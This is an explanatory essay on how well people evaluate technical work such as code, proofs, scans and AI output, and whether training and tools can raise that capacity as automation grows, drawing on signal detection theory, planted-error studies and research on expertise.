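# Training people to evaluate technical work, and whether their skill can keep pace with automation

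## What evaluating technical work involves and how it is measured

Evaluating technical work means judging whether a program, a proof, a data analysis or a similar product is correct and fit for use. Software engineers do it when they review each other's code, mathematicians when they referee papers for journals, and radiologists when they read scans. Until recently people also produced nearly all of this work, so the amount to check stayed roughly in line with the number of people able to check it. AI systems now produce code, proofs and papers much faster than people can read them, so getting enough sound human judgement has become a practical problem in software, science and AI safety.

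### Execution and evaluation

In *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), the economist Gan divides work into two functions. Execution produces a first version of something, such as code, a draft report or an estimate. Evaluation decides whether that output is correct and fit for use. Most occupations contain both. Gan scored all 19,265 task descriptions in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, by how much of each task is execution. In an audit of 200 tasks, the scores correlated 0.81 with the average of four human coders, though the coders disagreed considerably with one another. The distinction is therefore usable, but the boundary between the two functions is not sharp. Here, "evaluator" means anyone who does evaluation, whether their job title is reviewer, referee or radiologist.

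In software, a programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, for colleagues to examine before it joins the main program. The reviewer reads the altered lines, perhaps runs the program, and checks whether the change does what it should without breaking something elsewhere.

Refereeing a proof is slower. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 95 editors and publishers of mathematics journals, most of whom had also refereed. Referees rarely read line by line. They get an overview of the argument, find the key steps, and work through those in detail, but skip steps they could reconstruct themselves. A paper takes them eight to ten hours on average, but 50 hours is not unusual, and one mathematician recalled doing nothing else for about six weeks. Most journals ask only one referee to do this.

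In breast screening, a radiographer takes the X-ray and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. The comparison with code and proofs is imperfect because the radiologist looks for disease, not for a mistake in someone's work. Radiology is still the best measured of the three examples, because biopsies and later diagnoses reveal which readings were right.

### Why checking used to be the cheap part

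Many tasks are easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to confirm. Other tasks take about as long to check as to do. Understanding someone else's data-processing program, for example, can take as long as writing one. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. Preparation can make a task easier to check. Reading code for errors is tedious, but once someone has written a good set of test cases, any number of candidate programs can be checked quickly.

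The difficulty of evaluation also depends on what the evaluator has to establish. Confirming a bug that a colleague has pointed out is usually quick, but establishing that a program contains no serious bugs is harder, because the evaluator has to cover every place where one could be. This may explain why experienced people disagree about how easy checking is. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike proposes to automate most of the production of AI safety research and concentrate on evaluating it, which Leike claims is "a lot easier". But one of the mathematicians whom Greiffenhagen interviewed said that refereeing a paper well is almost as hard as writing one.

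Checking work can take less time than producing it by hand but more than producing it by machine. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) sets this out in a small model. Workers can either do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI, in which case they have to use the AI, check its output, and redo the task whenever the check turns up an error. As an invented example, suppose a task takes ten hours by hand, the AI's version takes almost no time and is right 80% of the time, and a two-hour check catches 80% of the bad versions. A worker who delegates and checks then spends 3.6 hours per task on average: two hours checking and 1.6 hours redoing. Checking has gone from nothing to more than half of the job, and 4% of the finished tasks are still wrong. A worker who skips the check spends almost no time but passes on errors in 20% of tasks. Careful workers in this model spend time on checking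 and more time on redoing the task when they find an error, so an employer who rewards only speed will get less checking.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies the argument to the whole economy. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying can fall. The gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. This conclusion follows largely from the assumed shapes of the two cost curves, so it is better read as a hypothesis than as a finding. It fits the paper's observation that people first adopted AI widely for things they could check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. According to MIT Sloan, line-by-line review is already becoming less workable because AI systems produce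 more code than one person can realistically audit.

Technical output has outgrown the supply of evaluators before, for reasons unrelated to AI. *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) describes how leading mathematics journals changed their procedure in the early 2000s. Submissions had risen sharply, but the experts whom editors wanted to consult were, in one editor's words, "still the same guys". Editors began asking senior mathematicians for a "quick opinion" on whether a result would matter if it were correct, which one editor expected to take one to five minutes. Only papers that passed went on to a full check, often by somebody younger. This reduced the number of full checks but did not make them faster.

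### Evaluation capacity

Evaluation capacity is the amount of work that a group of evaluators can judge in a given time at a stated accuracy. It depends on how many evaluators there are, how long each item takes them, and how well they tell flawed work from sound work. If twenty referees each have 50 hours a year and spend ten hours on each mathematics paper, they can judge 100 papers a year. If they spend five hours on each, they can judge 200, but their capacity has doubled only if they still catch as large a share of the wrong proofs and reject no larger a share of the correct ones. Hours and headcount are easy to record, but accuracy takes more work to define.

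### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′

Psychologists measure this kind of judgement with signal detection theory, which they first applied to perception, such as whether a listener can hear a tone. Its later uses include industrial inspection, medical diagnosis and jury verdicts (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). An evaluator receives a mixture of flawed and sound items and either flags each one or lets it pass. The hit rate is the share of flawed items that the evaluator flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items flagged. A hit rate means little on its own, since an evaluator who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%.

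The theory supposes that every item leaves the evaluator with some degree of suspicion. Flawed items arouse more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, because some errors look innocent and some sound work looks odd. The evaluator flags whatever exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold brings more hits and more false alarms together. To get more hits with fewer false alarms, the evaluator has to become better at telling the groups apart. The measure of that ability is sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime":

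d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0, while z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. An evaluator who catches 80% of flawed items and flags 10% of sound ones therefore has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.12. A d′ of 0 means that the evaluator cannot tell flawed items from sound ones. With a d′ of 2.12, an evaluator shown one flawed and one sound item side by side would pick out the flawed one about 93% of the time.

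When flawed items are rare, most of this evaluator's flags are wrong. If 20 of 1,000 items are flawed, the evaluator catches 16 of them but also flags 98 of the 980 sound ones, so only 16 of the 114 flags are right, or about one in seven. The table below keeps d′ at 2.12 for the same 1,000 items and varies only the threshold.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Flags raised | Flags that are right | Flawed items missed |
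|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 53% | 30 | 11 | 9 |
| 10% | 80% | 114 | 16 | 4 |
| 30% | 95% | 313 | 19 | 1 |

The evaluators in all three rows are equally able. Someone who looked only at misses would think the last one was best, while someone who had to follow up every flag would prefer the first. Confusing threshold with ability also leads to the wrong remedy. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as their working day goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually because their threshold changes. Remedies based on this finding would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity instead.

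The same arithmetic applies to breast screening. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* describes a Dutch programme in which two radiologists read each of 99,013 examinations. The programme caught 81% of the cancers and wrongly recalled about 3% of the healthy women. But only 19.8% of the women it recalled had cancer, because fewer than 1% of those screened did.

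Where to set the threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and researchers can measure the trade-off between the two. Van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, asked 21 Dutch radiologists to score their suspicion of each scan during ordinary work. In 40,829 readings, including 315 for women with cancer, the radiologists flagged 921 scans, 236 of them correctly. Their hit rate was 75% and their false-alarm rate 1.7%, which gives a d′ of about 2.8. The researchers used the suspicion scores to estimate results at other thresholds. Flagging one more scan in every hundred would find 0.29 more cancers per 1,000 readings, while flagging one fewer would lose 0.65.

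The same data show a weakness of d′, which is that its formula assumes suspicion varies as much among flawed items as among sound ones. If that were true here, a d′ of 2.8 would mean picking the cancer from a side-by-side pair about 98% of the time, but van der Waal and colleagues obtained 91% from the suspicion scores. The most likely reason is that cancers vary more than healthy scans in how alarming they look. It is safer to report d′ together with the two rates used to calculate it.

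### Testing an evaluator

Computing a hit rate requires knowing which items are flawed, so a test needs cases with known answers. *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography* describes a set of 110 mammograms: 15 with biopsy-confirmed cancer, 14 without cancer that experts would still have recalled, and 81 with nothing to justify a recall. Cancer is far more common in this set than in real screening. That keeps the test short, but readers who expect to find cancer may set a lower threshold for recall than they would at work.

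For code and similar work, Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, suggest planting known errors in otherwise verified material and scoring false alarms as well as misses. The score covers only the kinds of error that the testers thought to plant, and a precise estimate takes more cases than one might expect. In their example, 100 flawed and 100 sound items give a standard error of about 0.25 for d′, so the plausible range for the evaluator with a d′ of 2.12 is roughly 1.7 to 2.6. A test of that size could easily fail to detect a rise of 0.3 in one person's d′ after a course, so studies of training need many cases or many people.

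Some work has no answer key. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) discusses tasks "without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed", such as estimating how likely it is that an AI system is secretly scheming. If the experts who would write the key share the evaluator's blind spots, a high score shows little more than agreement with those experts.

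### What headcounts and approvals leave out

Organisations often describe their human checking by the number of reviewers, or by a rule that a person must approve each item. Neither description gives the reviewers' hit rate. In the batch of 1,000 items with 20 flaws, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right on 98% of items, while the evaluator with a d′ of 2.12 is right on 898, or about 90%. An audit that counted correct decisions would therefore score the first reviewer higher, even though that reviewer catches no flaws.

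A referee's approval can also mean less than outsiders suppose. Editors told Greiffenhagen that they want a referee to be convinced that a paper is most likely right, which amounts to a plausibility check. Some referees write that they did not check everything in detail, and one editor admitted to usually publishing "grudgingly" based on an unsatisfactory report. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky, quoted in *A Replication Crisis in Mathematics?*, thought the risk of inadequate checking was greatest with trusted authors, whose technical arguments are hardly ever checked in detail if they are hard to follow and resemble others known to be correct.

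Adding evaluators helps less than multiplying their individual miss rates suggests. *Screening mammography* reports results for 54,808 Danish examinations, each with two readers. Alone, the readers caught 65.6% and 61.6% of the cancers. Their consensus caught 72.0%, compared with the roughly 87% they would have caught if their misses had been independent and every flag by either reader had counted. Either they missed many of the same cancers or they talked each other out of some correct flags, but the totals don't show which. Automated checkers also complicate measurement, because a test taken with one running measures the person and the checker together. Gan and Gan recommend testing people both with and without the checker.

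### The question in two parts

Whether people can become better and faster at judging technical work depends on how far training, feedback and tools can raise d′ (how well a person distinguishes good work from bad) and reduce the hours spent on each item. It also depends on whether people stay accurate when they hurry.

The checked share, the fraction of all output that receives an adequate check, falls unless checking capacity grows as fast as output. Doubling every evaluator's speed offsets one doubling of output. If output doubles again the next year, capacity must also double again, through even faster evaluators, more of them, or checks that machines can carry out.

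## How well experts find errors, and what speed does to accuracy

### Errors planted in research papers

Medical journals have planted errors in papers to measure how many their peer reviewers catch. Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied identified an average of two. None found more than five, according to the later review *The Peer Review Process*. The trial found that neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made a difference to how well they did.

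For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a fictitious paper about a trial of the drug propranolol for migraine, containing 10 major and 13 minor errors. They sent it to all 262 reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and received 203 reviews, 199 of which included a recommendation.

| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
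| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |

Overall, the reviewers found about a third of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Still, only 15 wanted to accept the paper. A reviewer can miss most of the errors and still give the right verdict, because one serious error justifies rejection. The right verdict may be enough for an editor who only has to accept or reject the paper, but it is not much use to someone who has to repair the work or build on part of it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar point about research on human oversight of AI. Most of that research has measured whether judges reach the right verdict on a solution, and little has measured whether they find the flaw. The difference matters because someone who rejects a wrong proof for a bad reason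 may well accept the next wrong one.

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, objected in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that error counts misrepresent what reviewers do. Greenhalgh had reviewed a *BMJ* paper with eight planted errors, apparently the one from the Godlee trial, listing three fatal flaws and offering a fuller report, which the editors never requested. The objection is fair for reviewers who recommend rejection, who probably notice more errors than they report. It applies less to the 67 reviewers who asked for revisions to the migraine paper, since they had good reason to list whatever needed fixing. They reported 30% of the major errors.

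A larger trial gave a similar figure. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed results from 607 *BMJ* reviewers in a trial of reviewer training. Before any training, the reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29%. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that untrained reviewers in a *BMJ* training trial spent about 109 minutes on a manuscript. Every test paper in these studies was flawed, so they give hit rates but no false-alarm rates, and d′ can't be calculated.

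### Errors planted in code

Programmers have done about as well. In *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections* (1978), Glenford Myers gave 59 experienced professionals a small program with 15 known errors. Some ran the program and others read through it, and on average they found about a third of the errors. Individual results varied enormously. The most effective method was for two people to work separately and then pool their findings.

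Newer experiments imitate how programmers review pull requests today. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two security flaws. It wrote users' passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, which attackers can now break quickly. Of the 33 reviewers given no special instructions, one found the first flaw and seven found the second. The researchers told the other 117 to look for security problems, and about 46% of them found the first flaw and about 62% found the second. Giving some of them a security checklist as well did not noticeably improve the results.

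The uninstructed reviewers may have been able to find the flaws, but several said they had concentrated on other things, and one reported attending to "code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". The share of errors an evaluator finds therefore depends partly on what the evaluator thinks the review is for. Reviewers who are simply asked to "check this" may never look for the kind of error that matters most.

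Inattention was only part of the difficulty. In an earlier experiment, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 people a change of about 140 lines that failed to check its input properly. In one version, an attacker could use the gap to run commands on the database, a textbook attack. In the other, an employee could enter a negative number where only a positive one made sense. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Sixty of the 146 still did not find it. People found the textbook version much more easily, so recognising a familiar pattern seems to have helped.

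In both experiments, volunteers reviewed unfamiliar code with nothing at stake. Of the 522 people who opened the link to the 2022 study, 357 did not finish. Reviewers who know a program and will have to maintain it may do better, though they also have other work to do.

### How often experts agree

No answer key exists for whether a paper deserves publication, so researchers measure how often experts agree. In 2014 the programme chairs of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had two committees independently judge 166 of the submitted papers. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 26%. If each committee had accepted 22.5% of the papers by lottery, close to the conference's acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

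The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports disagreement on 23% of them, and again about half of the accepted list would have changed on a second run. The conference had grown several times over since the first experiment. Its decisions were not very consistent to begin with, and growth does not seem to have made them much less so.

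Much of this disagreement is about importance and taste, not about whether a paper is correct. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, revisited its data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) and estimated that half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective. The scores predicted later citations for rejected papers but not for accepted ones. They concluded that the process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

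Experts also disagree about more ordinary work. For GDPval, a set of tasks drawn from 44 occupations, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI asked experienced professionals to compare an AI's product with one by a human expert from the same field, without saying which was which. Two graders gave the same verdict 71% of the time. If each comparison had one right answer, ties never occurred, and graders made mistakes independently, that rate would mean each grader was right about 82% of the time. But many pairs were probably close, so some of the disagreement was about preference rather than error. And if graders tended to make the same mistakes, 82% would be an overestimate.

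### What happens when evaluators hurry

*The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (Sokolovskaya et al., 2015) is a small study of whether evaluators stay accurate when they work faster. Five radiologists read some CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and others at twice that speed. The rate of major misses was 10% at normal speed and 26.6% at double speed.

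Suppose these figures held for a radiologist who normally reads ten scans in a morning. At normal speed, the radiologist would produce nine reports without a major miss and one with a major miss. At double speed, those numbers would rise to about 15 and five. The 63% increase in reports without a major miss might tempt a hospital with a long queue, but about five times as many patients would have a serious finding overlooked. Five readers are too few to give a reliable figure for radiology as a whole, and people who have just doubled their pace may do worse than people who are used to it.

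Patent offices offer evidence from ordinary work on a much larger scale. A US patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and not obvious, mostly by searching earlier patents and publications, and has about 19 hours on average for each application. The office expects examiners to work faster after each promotion, so it cuts their hours per application, typically by 10 to 15% each time. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) compares the same examiners before and after these cuts. With less time, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the additional patents were of below-average quality.

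Promotion also brings experience and authority, which could make an examiner readier to approve, but experience should improve the choice of which patents to grant, and the extra ones were worse than average. Time pressure should also lead examiners to grant more, because they have to find earlier work and write an argument from it to reject an application, but need no such evidence to grant one. The same is probably true of referees and code reviewers, who can approve in one line but have to explain an objection.

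The 2022 code review experiment also has some evidence on time, although the reviewers had no time limit. Those who took longer were more likely to find the password in the error log. The link with time was weaker for the outdated MD5 method and could have been chance. One plausible explanation is that a reviewer who knows MD5 is unsafe needs only to see the name, while finding the logging flaw requires working out what the program writes when something fails. If so, hurrying does the most harm to checks that require following the logic of the work.

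### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of the targets in a search when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), where volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools in a task modelled on airport luggage screening. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

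*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the same effect among professionals. The researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a breast screening practice over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases in a single batch, so that half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%. Tests with a high share of flawed items can therefore overstate how well evaluators find errors at work.

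Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that people miss rare targets mostly because they raise their threshold for reporting one, since false alarms also became less frequent when targets were rare. People also give up searching sooner. This is partly sensible, since it avoids false alarms when nearly everything is sound, but it is dangerous when a miss could do great harm, as with a cancer or a security flaw in a bank's software.

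These experiments used pictures and scans, so applying their results to AI output is an inference. Reading a proof or a program is slower and involves more reasoning. But a reviewer who has approved fifty sound pull requests in a row has much the same reason to expect the next one to be fine. If the effect carries over, people will get worse at catching AI errors as AI systems make fewer of them. The table applies Wolfe's miss rates to 1,000 pieces of work.

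| Share of items flawed | Flawed items | Share missed | Flawed items that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

Better output still leaves fewer errors after review, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of the flawed items. Between the second row and the third, the number of flawed items falls tenfold, but the number that get through falls only about fivefold. That number could even rise if the volume of output grows more than fivefold. An organisation that measured its reviewers' hit rate when a tenth of the output was flawed would also be relying on a figure that was no longer accurate. Automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's answer, could lead reviewers to miss even more errors.

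### Short checks of long projects

Comparing production time with evaluation time shows how much work a person might get through. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. They gave the briefs to AI systems. Trained evaluators then compared each result with a paid professional's version and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. Three evaluators judged each project by majority vote.

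The professionals took 28.9 hours per project on average, with a median of 11.5 hours. The evaluators had at most 20 minutes per evaluation and took 11.4 on average, less than a hundredth of the average production time. The three evaluators together took about 34 minutes per project, or about a fiftieth.

These ratios are more favourable than most evaluators could expect. Each evaluator could compare the work with a finished, professional version of the same project, which someone commissioning new work does not have. The researchers also left out work that was hard to judge on their web platform, such as the parts of a program that run on a server, and work whose results take time to appear. Most of the AI's failures were easy to see. About 36% of the deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. One kind of failure was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight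 minutes.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of their skill than it seems, because even the best AI system in the October 2025 study completed only 2.5% of the projects acceptably. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of the work at random would have agreed 95% of the time. A harder task is a better test of how finely they could judge. When evaluators had to decide which of two AI versions came closer to meeting the brief, or call it a tie, they took 17.4 minutes on average and agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. Most disagreements involved a tie, and evaluators rarely preferred opposite versions.

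Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. Eleven minutes is often enough to find one obvious reason to reject a project, but responsibly accepting 29 hours of work takes longer. As AI systems improve, evaluators will spend more of their time on acceptances, so evaluating a project is likely to take longer.

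### When the evaluator's answer is wrong

An evaluator who is less capable than the producer can still do a useful job if someone supplies a correct answer for comparison. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to contribute unpublished calculations from their own research fields, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. They collected 50 and converted the answers into hard-to-guess numbers that a computer could grade. Then they gave the problems to AI systems that could search the web and run programs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

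Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of the AI's answers wrong. When they went back to the experts who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these, the AI's answer was right in every case. The experts also had a considerable advantage, because they chose the problems and many had adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers, so they could reuse their own notes and code.

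Faulty answer keys are common in this field. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited physicists to audit six widely used sets of physics problems. One was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions written by experts. The auditors examined 98 of its questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed on every attempt. The question or official solution was defective in 86 cases, the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer in four, and the model was wrong in eight. A problem from another set asked for the energy of a magnetic system to three decimal places but left out a convention that changes the result by a factor of four. Across all six sets, the auditors attributed 19 of 308 apparent errors to the model.

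The real mistakes were not always easy to see. In one problem the model correctly worked out three numbers, 48, 16 and 128. The question asked for their sum, but the model added up their reciprocals, 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128. A reader who followed the physics and approved each step could easily miss the error in the last line.

Once the evaluator makes more mistakes than the producer, most disagreements are the evaluator's fault. Suppose an AI gets 20 of 1,000 problems wrong, and the experts' answer key is wrong on 10% of the problems. If the two never make the same mistake, the key will flag all 20 of the AI's errors along with 98 of its 980 correct answers, so about five in six flags will be false alarms. Experts who trusted the key would reject 98 good answers, and using it to train the AI would teach the AI to get those problems wrong.

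Rechecking every disagreement would correct this, and the physicists did roughly that for most of these problem sets. But it misses cases where the key and the AI make the same mistake, because those look like correct answers. Rechecking also takes time. A computer can compare two numbers instantly, but finding out which is wrong may mean repeating the calculation. For one TheoPhysEval problem, about black holes, a physicist who helped write the original paper had spent about a day on that calculation.

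## How people become able to judge technical work

Experienced evaluators recognise some errors on sight and find others by working through the material step by step. They get better at both when they learn which of their judgements were wrong. Much of the evidence for this comes from chess, where players' results show how good they are.

### Patterns, checking and feedback

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to set up each position from memory. In middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master lost this advantage and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions, so the master did not simply have a better memory.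 The study had only three players, but earlier experiments by Adriaan de Groot had given the same result. Fernand Gobet and Simon later pooled the studies of random boards and found that experts keep a slight advantage on them, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*.

Chase and Simon proposed that people can hold only about five things in mind at once, but that for a chess master each can be a familiar group of four or five pieces. Later estimates are that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 of these patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn. The patterns also direct attention. De Groot found that masters consider no more moves than weaker players do, but the moves they consider are better. Recognising the name MD5 as a warning sign probably directs a code reviewer's attention in a similar way.

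Patterns are less useful when the material is unusual. The chess master remembered 81% of the pieces in positions from a book of master games, but only 62% in an earlier set that included weaker players' games and positions in the middle of an exchange of pieces. The master complained that some positions in the earlier set looked "unreasonable". Code reviewers may have the same trouble with AI-written programs that solve a problem in a way no colleague would.

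People can also recognise something and be wrong. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives the example of a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, with the bat costing a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. A few seconds of arithmetic would show that it costs 5, but about half the students at top American universities gave the wrong answer, as did up to 90% at less selective ones. Experts who work under pressure combine recognition with checking. Klein found that fire commanders usually think of a single plan, imagine carrying it out to see whether it would work, and change it if it wouldn't.

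Checking a proof mostly means asking why each line follows from the ones before. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), tracked the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students as they judged six short proofs. One was meant to show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It relied on the false claim that every number that leaves a remainder of 1 has a prime factor that also does. The number 9 is a counterexample, since its only prime factor is 3, which leaves a remainder of 3. All 12 mathematicians rejected the proof, but eight of the 18 students accepted it.

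The two groups did not differ reliably in how long they took, but the mathematicians' eyes moved between lines about 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. In the proof about primes, which Inglis and Alcock analysed in detail, the mathematicians did this especially where the reader had to supply a missing reason. The students spent a larger share of their time on the formulas.

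Experts are not always aware of how they check work. Mathematicians often tell interviewers that they get an overview before reading the details, as Greiffenhagen's referees did. Inglis and Alcock saw no sign of this in their participants' eye movements, even for one mathematician who claimed to do it. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, a later eye-tracking study, found no skimming of research-level papers either. A referee who spends ten hours on a paper may read differently from a volunteer at a screen, but teachers should be wary of experts' general descriptions of their own methods. Asking about particular cases may work better. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a premature baby had an infection before blood tests showed it, but could not at first say how. Researchers went through specific incidents with them, identified the signs, including some new to the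 medical literature, and used them to teach new nurses.

Feedback corrects both the patterns reviewers recognize and how they check work. A reviewer who hears that an approved change crashed the program learns a new warning sign and where to look more carefully next time. Misleading feedback can reinforce mistakes instead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was often right about which patients would develop typhoid, because the doctor was infecting them. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients.

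### Deliberate practice and its critics

The best-known theory of how people become experts comes from *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993). It attributes most of the difference between experts and everyone else, and among experts themselves, to deliberate practice, meaning effortful activities designed to improve performance. A violinist, for example, might spend an hour on a passage that a teacher has picked out, listen to each attempt and try again. Ericsson and his colleagues asked violinists at a music academy how much they had practised each year. By the age of 20, the best group had practised for more than 10,000 hours on average, the good group for about 7,800 and the least accomplished for about 4,600.

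*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 88 studies of practice in different fields, with 11,135 participants. It calculated the share of the variation in performance that was associated with variation in hours of practice, which is the square of the correlation between the two. The figures below include a later correction from *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020). The last column converts each share into the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one who has practised more also performs better. The conversion assumes that practice and performance follow bell curves.

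| Field | Variation explained by practice | Chance that the more practised person is better |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 24% | 66% |
| Music | 23% | 66% |
| Sports | 20% | 65% |
| Education | 5% | 57% |
| Professions | 1% | 53% |
| All fields | 14% | 62% |

Practice also explained more of the variation in more predictable activities. The original figures were 24% for highly predictable activities such as running, 12% for moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% for unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency.

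Ericsson objected that most of the 88 studies had not measured deliberate practice. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (2019), Ericsson and Harwell wrote that deliberate practice requires a qualified teacher who sets a goal for the individual student, a practice task that gives immediate feedback, and repeated attempts. They also recognised a weaker form, purposeful practice, which people design for themselves. After dropping the results that fitted neither description, they found that practice explained 29% of the variation in performance, or 61% after correcting for measurement error.

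The correction matters because people remember their practice imperfectly, which makes its link with performance look weaker than it is. The standard method divides the observed share of variation by the product of the two measures' reliabilities, each on a scale where 1 means no error. An increase from 29% to 61% implies a reliability of about 0.69 for each measure, if the two are equal. If each were 0.8, the corrected share would be 45%. Whether practice explains most of the variation in performance therefore depends partly on how accurately people remember their practice.

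Hambrick and colleagues replied that Ericsson kept changing the definition of deliberate practice. In an earlier commentary, he had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several he had written or previously cited as evidence for the theory. Hambrick and colleagues also pointed to a survey of chess players in Buenos Aires, where the practice needed to become a master ranged from 3,016 to 23,608 hours. Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated the violinist study in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* and found that hours of practice no longer matched each level of skill. The effect of practice was still substantial, though considerably smaller than in the original. Practice designed by a teacher explained no more of the differences in skill than practising alone did, which counts against Ericsson's insistence on a teacher.

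The critics accept that training can improve a person's performance enormously. They dispute how far practice explains why some people end up better than others. The 1% figure for professions is therefore less discouraging than it looks. It is also a poor estimate, because it comes from seven results covering 321 people.

For evaluators, the more useful part of the theory is the distinction between practising and merely doing a job, which Ericsson and Harwell call "naïve practice". A reviewer may approve thousands of changes without ever learning which approvals were mistakes, so years of experience alone are weak evidence of skill. Trainers in short programmes try to supply this feedback with practice cases whose answers they know.

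### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman and Klein had both spent decades studying experts' intuitions, Kahneman focusing on how they go wrong and Klein on experts who got them right. When they compared their evidence, they agreed that people develop trustworthy intuition only under two conditions. The environment has to be regular, so that what the expert can observe is reliably connected with what happens later. The expert also needs long practice with quick and clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a similar consensus in the wider field that expertise develops only under certain conditions.

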